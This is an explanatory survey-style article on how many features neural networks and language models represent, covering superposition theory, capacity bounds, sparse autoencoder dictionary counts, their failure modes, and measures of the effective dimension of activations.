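The same method fits three features into two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2, so when only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative and a ReLU sets them to zero. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

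### What small networks learn

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list using the transpose of the same weights, a bias and a ReLU. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

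With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. When they were zero 80 per cent of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions. Representing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature but adds interference to others. The interference does less damage when features are rarely active together and a ReLU can remove the negative part.

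One measure of how features share the available dimensions is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where |w_i| is the length of w_i and the sum includes feature i itself. Elhage and colleagues call an equivalent quantity the feature's dimensionality, while *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls it capacity. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the pentagon reaches that limit, since 5 × 2/5 = 2. This limits the average share per feature but not the number of features, because the shares can keep shrinking. It also does not establish whether any decoder could read a feature with a tiny share.

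In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average share tended to stay at 1 or 1/2 over a range of sparsities. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" which results would apply to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry came partly from their particular setup.

One reason for doubt was that most of these features were independent, whereas real ones often occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made features always occur together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room and nearby directions if there wasn't. With even less room, the networks merged the features into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

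Prieto and colleagues extended this to real text. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct the lists. They found that interference could help as well as harm. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the network gave them overlapping directions, and the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better in real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames also appeared. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, a pattern that researchers had already seen in language models but that the earlier account of superposition had not explained.

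In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder reached an R² of about 0.5. By this test, 522 words were in superposition and readable by a linear decoder, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. That makes 4,595 words in 800 dimensions, though a stricter threshold could only have lowered the total.

### How many directions fit

The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among d directions of length one in m dimensions:

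largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is about 0.016. It hardly limits the number of directions, because it stays below 1/√4,096, also about 0.016, however many there are. It does show that some interference is unavoidable, and the effect depends on how many features are active. Suppose the million directions are spread as evenly as possible, the signs of their overlaps are random, and all active features have strength 1. With ten active features, the other nine typically change a reading by about 0.05. With a thousand, the typical error is about 0.5, which makes it hard to tell an active feature from an inactive one.

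Results related to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions, show how many directions fit in m dimensions if some overlap is acceptable. Garg and colleagues give a proof that uses random directions, in which every entry is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). If this chance times the number of pairs is below one, some set of directions has no pair that overlaps by more than μ. About e^(mμ²/4) directions are therefore guaranteed to fit, and more may fit.

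| Largest overlap allowed | Directions guaranteed, width 4,096 | Directions guaranteed, width 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | about 28,000 | about 780 million |
| 0.15 | about 10 billion | about 10^20 |
| 0.20 | about 6 × 10^17 | about 4 × 10^35 |

Doubling a layer's width squares the number of features it could represent. The allowed overlap between features matters just as much, since raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the number from tens of thousands to ten billion.

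### Reading several features at once

When many features are active at once, small overlaps between their directions can add up to a large decoding error. If ten features are active at strength 1 and every overlap is 0.1, the error in reading one of them can reach 0.9, nearly as large as the feature itself. If at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, keeping all overlaps below ε/k is enough to keep the error below ε for every combination. With random directions for d features, this takes a width of k² log d / ε², up to a constant factor.

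Garg and colleagues proved that no linear decoder can do much better. For a fixed tolerance, and as long as k is small compared with d, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(d/k). If the layer is much narrower than this, at least one feature's reading picks up interference of more than ε/k from each of k other features, all with the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together. The bound holds even if the decoder reads a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. Garg and colleagues used this freedom to construct an arrangement where all the feature directions are nearly parallel and a linear decoder can still read each feature.

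A more powerful decoder can work with less width. One such decoder is basis pursuit, which comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Of all the lists of feature strengths that would produce h, basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every combination of k active features exactly from a width of order k log(d/k). The table gives the formulas' values for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out constant factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

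| Features active at once | Basis pursuit | Linear decoder, lower bound | Linear decoder, sufficient width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for basis pursuit, while the width that suffices for a linear decoder quadruples. But basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for every input, which takes far more computation than one layer of a network can do. A layer could therefore store features that an outside observer can recover but the next layer can't use directly.

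Adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear reading does not reduce the order of the width needed, according to Garg and colleagues. This is compatible with the one-dimensional example, where the ReLU was essential, because the theorem allows no failures and the decoder in that example fails whenever both features are active. That decoder still gets a good score because both features are rarely active together.

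The number of features grows exponentially with width only if the number active at once stays fixed. In the toy models, each feature was active on a fixed share of inputs, so adding features also increased the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the compressed-sensing limit then grows only in proportion to width. Leaving out constants again, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1 per cent of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1 per cent of the time. Whether the number of features a language model could represent grows in proportion to its width or exponentially therefore depends on how many are active at once.

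### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, it might combine "the text is in French" and "the text is about cooking" into "the text is in French and about cooking". In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many of these pairwise ANDs at once, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. They proved that a network with m neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m ANDs.

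The argument relies on counting tasks. A list of D pairs can come in D! different orders (D × (D − 1) × … × 1), and each order is a separate task because it assigns the outputs differently. A network design that can perform every task needs different weights for each one, and distinguishing them takes on the order of D log D bits. A fixed number of layers with m neurons each has on the order of m² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, D can be at most on the order of m²/log m. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, this limit is about 1.4 million for 4,096 neurons per layer and 5.2 million for 8,192. The number of features a layer can store, by contrast, may grow exponentially with its width.

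The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share of the relevant inputs that is below half. But it applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in the family, and a single task may need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and others that computes the AND of every pair of d features with a width that grows roughly as √d, although there are about d²/2 outputs. Adler and Shavit note that their bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and that Boolean functions don't capture the continuous values in real networks.

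They also built networks that come close to the limit without making errors. When at most two inputs are active, these networks compute D ANDs with on the order of √D × log D neurons. The simplest version assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both inputs, x and y, to all of them. Each neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap only slightly, so averaging over a set and applying a threshold removes the interference from shared neurons. Inputs that feed into many ANDs need a different scheme. The construction also extends to more active inputs, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

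Small trained networks can learn to compute in superposition too. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The direct method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were very rarely active, every neuron helped compute many of them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and found shared sets of neurons like those in the theoretical construction. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit these sets, and their accuracy broke down.

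A third case shows that such evidence can easily mislead. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which 50 neurons seemed to compute ReLU for 100 features, with a lower error than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study found that the setup had mixed the features in the target outputs, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100, using five to seven neurons for each, though the outputs were weaker than they should have been. The number of features the 50 neurons computed therefore depended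 on the training objective.

A probe can also find computed features that the network never uses. Hänni and others showed that suitable random networks make the AND of every pair of inputs readable without any training. The number of features a probe can read could therefore be far higher than the number that affect the network's behaviour.

### Why width alone gives no number

Even a one-dimensional layer has no fixed number of features. If each of the two features in the earlier example is active 5 per cent of the time, the ReLU decoder scores about 0.95 on both. The layer can therefore store two features this way if the required score is 0.9. The arrangement fails if the required score is 0.99, if the features are active 20 per cent of the time (which lowers the score to 0.75), or if the decoder has to be linear. A claim about how many features fit in a layer of any width needs to specify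 how many are active at once, how much error is acceptable, and what kind of decoder reads them. If any decoder is allowed, the precision of the activations matters too.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a feature. Elhage and colleagues preferred to count the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They rejected counting every function of the input, because "cat plus car" would then be as much a feature as "cat" or "car". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares different lists of features that describe the same activations exactly. If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, a shorter list may still exist, but it needs at least twice as many active features to describe some inputs. Preferring descriptions with few active features per input can therefore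 favour a longer list.

In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, for 1,000 cities. The network learned each city's two map coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the part of the city vectors that held these coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only that part. The network therefore relied mostly on two features, far fewer than the 1,000 that counting one per city would give.

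## How many features have been found in language models

Theory does not determine how many features a layer contains, so researchers have looked for them in trained models. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Researchers call each entry a *latent* because it may not match a feature that the model uses. When people say that a language model has millions of features, they are quoting counts of latents.

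### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and record the vector there for millions of tokens of text. They also choose how many latents the dictionary will have, usually many times the number of entries in the vector.

For each vector, the autoencoder's encoder scores every latent by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adding a constant. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its score and adds up the results to produce an approximate copy of the vector. Training adjusts the encoder's weights and the directions to make the copies more accurate.

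Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i |d_i|

where x is the vector, x̂ is the copy, f_i is the score of latent i after a ReLU, and d_i is that latent's direction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using latents, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the copies worse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Their loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly.

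Suppose a vector is (1.2, 1.7) and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder scores each latent by how far the vector extends along its direction, the scores are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. With k = 1, only the third latent stays active, and the copy is 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.25, 1.66). Its squared error is less than 0.1 per cent of the vector's squared length. The first two latents would copy the vector exactly, but both would have to be active. A good copy therefore does not show whether the model represented one feature here or two.

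The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, and training can only leave some of them unused, so no step in this procedure counts features.

### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to about 131,000 latents on a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The researchers chose these sizes, which are all powers of two. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

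Some latents never activate. Both groups called a latent dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens.

| Model | Latents | Dead | Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Amodei's figure of "over 30 million features" for Claude 3 Sonnet matches the size of the largest dictionary, but only about 12 million of that dictionary's latents were live. The share of dead latents mostly reflects the training recipe. Gao and colleagues had up to 90 per cent dead latents before they changed how they initialized the encoder and added a second loss that retrains inactive latents. The table is not evidence that GPT-4 has more features than Claude 3 Sonnet.

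Since 2024, researchers have put much of their effort into covering more layers. The widest dictionary in Shi and colleagues' list of those trained on frontier models is still the one with 34 million latents. In 2025, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on a model with 18 layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates an MLP block's output from its input, and a cross-layer transcoder does this for several layers at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a second release, with autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Dictionaries that span layers take a lot of compute because, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

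Adding up the latents of several layers can count the same feature more than once, because a direction written into the residual stream can stay there for many layers, and each layer's dictionary may include it again. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) used one dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of a model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984. Google DeepMind's first release had more than 30 million latents in total, and according to Shi and colleagues it came with a warning that this did not mean 30 million features.

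Figures in the tens of thousands often have an equally simple origin. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a common practice and set the number of latents to 32 times the model's width. For Gemma-2-2B, whose width is 2,304, this gave 73,728 latents.

### Which concepts get their own latent

To find out how complete their dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that represented particular concepts. They gave the model a short prompt about each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

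Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They also tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts common in the training text nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not.

The cut-off depended on the size of the dictionary. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is roughly one appearance in every 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. This rule predicts how rare a concept a dictionary of a given size can capture,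 but not how many concepts the model has in total. It is equally compatible with Amodei's guess of a billion concepts in a small model and with a number ten times smaller or larger.

A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the copied activations. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary could express New York City by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Whether New York City then counts as a third feature depends on how a feature is defined.

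### Whether a larger dictionary reveals a total

If a layer had a fixed number of equally common features and each took one latent, the reconstruction error would fall until the dictionary had a latent for every feature, and then stay level. The measured error has no such turning point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is the error from always guessing the average vector. For 32 active latents per token, it comes to about

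error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of latents.

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11 per cent of the part of the error that shrinks, and this trend holds steadily over the range the researchers tested. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the copies from their largest dictionary, the remaining error made GPT-4's predictions only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

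The constant surprised Gao and colleagues, who could not explain it. They suggest that the activations may contain something like random noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Shi and colleagues tested this idea on purely random data, where the error fell roughly as n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and more than 30 million times as many for random data.

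Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of each vector that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Using existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they tried to predict this error from the vector itself by linear regression. The average R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary. With the number of active latents held fixed, wider dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error, while the rest stayed about the same in the middle layers they studied. Wider dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones.

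Engels and colleagues conclude that the predictable part contains features that larger dictionaries would eventually find, and that the unpredictable part contains fewer such features. Their evidence is that new autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part made worse copies and had latents that were harder to interpret than those trained on the predictable part. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they estimate by extrapolation that about 19 per cent of the variance would remain however wide the dictionary became. This figure can't be converted into a number of missing features, because nobody knows whether the remainder consists of features.

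Even zero reconstruction error would not reveal how many features a model has, because a dictionary could achieve it without containing any information about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent by having a latent for every possible direction.

### How one feature can take up many latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, and a second one adds nothing. If all features were like this, N latents would go to the N most common features, and the error would fall as a power law as N grew, provided the features became rarer at a suitable rate.

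Other features vary in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. An autoencoder can cover a circle with four latents or with dozens, each active on a shorter arc. Each extra latent lowers the loss slightly. When the circle is much more common than the features still missing, adding another latent to it may lower the loss more than finding a new feature. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

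Michaud and colleagues also worked out what happens if all features can absorb latents. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. The share of latents that correspond to separate features then approaches zero as the dictionary grows.

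They do not know whether this happens in real dictionaries, and they give evidence against it. When they varied the strength of an artificial feature as well as its position, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. If hundreds of latents represented one feature, many would point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in the Gemma dictionaries had such close neighbours.

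### Splitting and absorption

Finer division, which researchers call splitting, does happen in real dictionaries on a smaller scale. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven, all more specific, in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which Templeton and colleagues could not match to any similar latent in the smallest. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary therefore cover new subjects, while others divide old ones more finely.

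The finer divisions might be real distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective can also produce them when the data has no such distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two features, each a cloud of random points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, across a wide range of penalties for active latents. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a simple yes-or-no property spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

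Absorption is a related fault, in which a latent for a general property does not activate in some cases where the property is present. Chanin and others found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that activated on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter. When the researchers switched off that latent, the model became much worse at naming the letter.

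The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length one. With a latent for each, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction. Its direction has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41 in the loss that Templeton and colleagues used. Training therefore favours a dictionary with one latent for "short" and another for "begins with S, except for *short*". There are still two latents, but they no longer correspond one to one with the two properties.

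In tests by Chanin and others, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose as dictionaries got wider and sparser. The Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input well without the rest, which keeps general latents general. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variance. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for its second release. The design improves results on the first-letter task, but it imposes a hierarchy that the researchers chose. Narrow dictionaries have difficulties too, because with too few latents they merge features that often occur together.

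### Whether two dictionaries agree

If the latents were the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds should find the same latents. Leask and others, in work that Shi and colleagues summarise, compared two dictionaries of 3,072 latents. In one dictionary, 94 per cent of the latents had an overlap of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other. That is fairly good agreement, but the percentage depends on the threshold, and the dictionaries were small. Autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's predictions, not to copy its activations, learned different latents from one seed to the next.

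A study by Gerasimov and others, also in the survey, examined which latents reappear across training runs. The stable latents accounted for most of the accuracy in reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare patterns of spelling or wording, and individually they had little effect. As a group, however, they occupied the same low-dimensional parts of the activation space in every run. This suggests that those parts belong to the model, but that the number of latents they are divided into depends on the training run.

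Leask and others also asked whether latents are *canonical*, meaning that the list is unique and complete and that its entries can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Those with no close match in the smaller dictionary lowered its squared error by about 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To see whether latents break down further, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, but accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in those directions. Many of the 49,152 latents may therefore be combinations of more basic ones. But the researchers also chose the number 2,304, and they did not test whether the model uses the smaller pieces.

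### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on a problem with a known answer. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. To make the task easier, they gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if its overlap with at least one latent was above 0.8.

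When all features were equally common, the widely used BatchTopK design explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the plain TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be true of real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. A dictionary can have exactly the right number of entries and reproduce its input fairly well even when most of its entries are wrong.

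Nobody has the correct list of features for a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary dictionaries with ones they had kept from learning properly. They fixed the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version, let the directions move but kept an overlap of at least 0.8 with those values in another, and froze the encoder in a third. If the usual tests measure whether a dictionary has found the model's features, these versions should do much worse.

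| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether descriptions of latents predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Shi and colleagues make several points in defence of the trained dictionaries. The restricted versions still learned something, because only part of each was frozen. With five latents, the gap in finding known concepts was 3 to 8 per cent of the trained score, larger than with one. The editing test worked well at only one of the three layers, since all the dictionaries scored close to 0.5 at the other two. On a task whose mechanism inside GPT-2 small researchers already largely understood, a dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

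Autoencoders can also be checked on models that play board games, because the state of the board is known. In a chess study by Karvonen and others, autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 on whether single latents matched facts about the position. Autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights scored only 0.11, so those trained on the chess model had found something it had learned. But linear probes on the same chess model activations scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed much of the information in them.

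There is also good evidence that some individual latents match something the model uses. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Results like this don't show what share of the other millions of latents also match something the model uses, so they don't justify treating the total number of latents as a count of features.

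Shi and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries are feasible but "do not yet provide a reliable inventory" of a model's features. In their view, the question "How many features does a model have?" needs to be restated before anyone can answer it. They find no study that identifies one dictionary width as correct.

### Counting pieces of the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures its input along one direction and outputs the result along another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

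For each input, the method tries to minimise the number of subcomponents it marks as necessary. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the others are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that change the output most. This requirement should discourage splitting. Suppose the method split one useful piece into eleven narrow ones, each marked as necessary for a different kind of text. On any one text, the other ten would count as unnecessary, so the procedure could keep some and remove others. If those ten also reacted to that text, the output would change depending on which were removed, and training would penalise the split.

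The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. About 6,500 to 7,000 of these stayed in use. Shi and colleagues report that the number remained in that range in repeat runs with half, twice and four times as many starting subcomponents. For transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents rose with dictionary size. If the method were finding units that the model really has, one would hope to see a stable count, and no sparse autoencoder study described here has produced one.

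The result comes from one small model and from the method's developers. The trained subcomponents also don't fully meet the requirement, because a longer adversarial search still found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. The count could depend on other settings, such as how strongly training penalises the use of many subcomponents at once. A subcomponent is a piece of computation, so even a firm total of 7,000 would not be the number of properties the model represents. Several subcomponents may work together as one mechanism, and Bushnaq and colleagues provide a separate method for grouping them, which would lower the count.

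## How many dimensions the activations occupy

Researchers can also measure how widely a layer's activations spread, which requires no dictionary. A layer of width 4,096 represents each token as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but the points for real text don't fill that space evenly. Their *effective dimension* is the number of dimensions needed to describe them to a stated accuracy. For the same layer, it can be near ten or in the thousands, depending on the criterion for counting a dimension.

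### Measuring the spread

Researchers record a layer's vectors for many inputs, subtract the average vector, and compute the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. If a layer has two coordinates that always equal each other, its vectors lie on a diagonal line, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other is zero.

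The simplest measure is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the variance. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. The first direction accounts for 67 per cent of the variance and the first two for 83 per cent, so the dimension is two at a threshold of 80 per cent and three at 99 per cent.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

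where the λs are the eigenvalues. For 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly m. A related measure, the entropy rank, turns the eigenvalues into shares p_i of the total and computes exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), which gives about 2.4 here. It is more sensitive to small eigenvalues.

These measures can differ widely. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a thousand others are 0.1 each, the participation ratio is about 4, the entropy rank is 63, and it takes 981 directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance.

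### Why a circle has one dimension or two

Points spread evenly around a circle vary as much vertically as horizontally, so the two eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is 2. But one number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on the circle. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a set that may be curved, so a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

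Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring points. The two-neighbour method finds the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, r_1, and to its second nearest, r_2. It assumes that points are spread evenly at this small scale, so the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the distance r_2. On a line, half of that stretch is closer than r_2/2, so the ratio r_2/r_1 is above 2 for half of the points. In a plane, a disc of half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the ratio is above 2 for only a quarter of them. In d dimensions, the probability that the ratio is above m is

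m^(−d)

The dimension that best fits N points is N divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their ratios. If four random points on a circle have ratios of 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, the logarithms add up to 3.99, and the estimate is 4/3.99, or about 1. Real studies use thousands of points. In ten dimensions, half of the ratios are below 1.07, so small disturbances to the distances can change the estimate a lot. A variant called GRIDE reduces this problem by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th.

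### The rise and fall across layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied the two-neighbour method to transformers trained on protein sequences and images. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in all three models, although their widths ranged from 480 to 2,560. Earlier work that compared protein sequences directly, without a network, found an intrinsic dimension between 6 and 12, so the low plateau may be due more to the proteins than to the networks.

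Language models show a similar rise and fall. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They gave the models 20-word passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web collection, and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. The intrinsic dimension of these vectors was in the tens at most. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. When they shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer, so the peak depends on the model processing meaningful text.

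Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found the same pattern in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, most clearly in the outputs of the MLP blocks. Larger models tended to peak relatively earlier and end at a lower dimension. In most models, the peak was close to the layer where a confident answer first emerged.

### Whether wider models use more dimensions

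In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) compared seven Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on samples of 10,000 passages from the kind of text the models were trained on. For every 1,000 entries added to the width, the number of dimensions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance rose by about 810, while the intrinsic dimension rose by less than two. Wider models therefore spread their activations over many more directions, but the number of ways a point can vary locally hardly changes.

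The linear and intrinsic dimensions can move in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues generated sentences from a fixed template with 12 slots and 50 possible words per slot. Shuffling the words in these sentences raised the linear dimension and lowered the intrinsic one.

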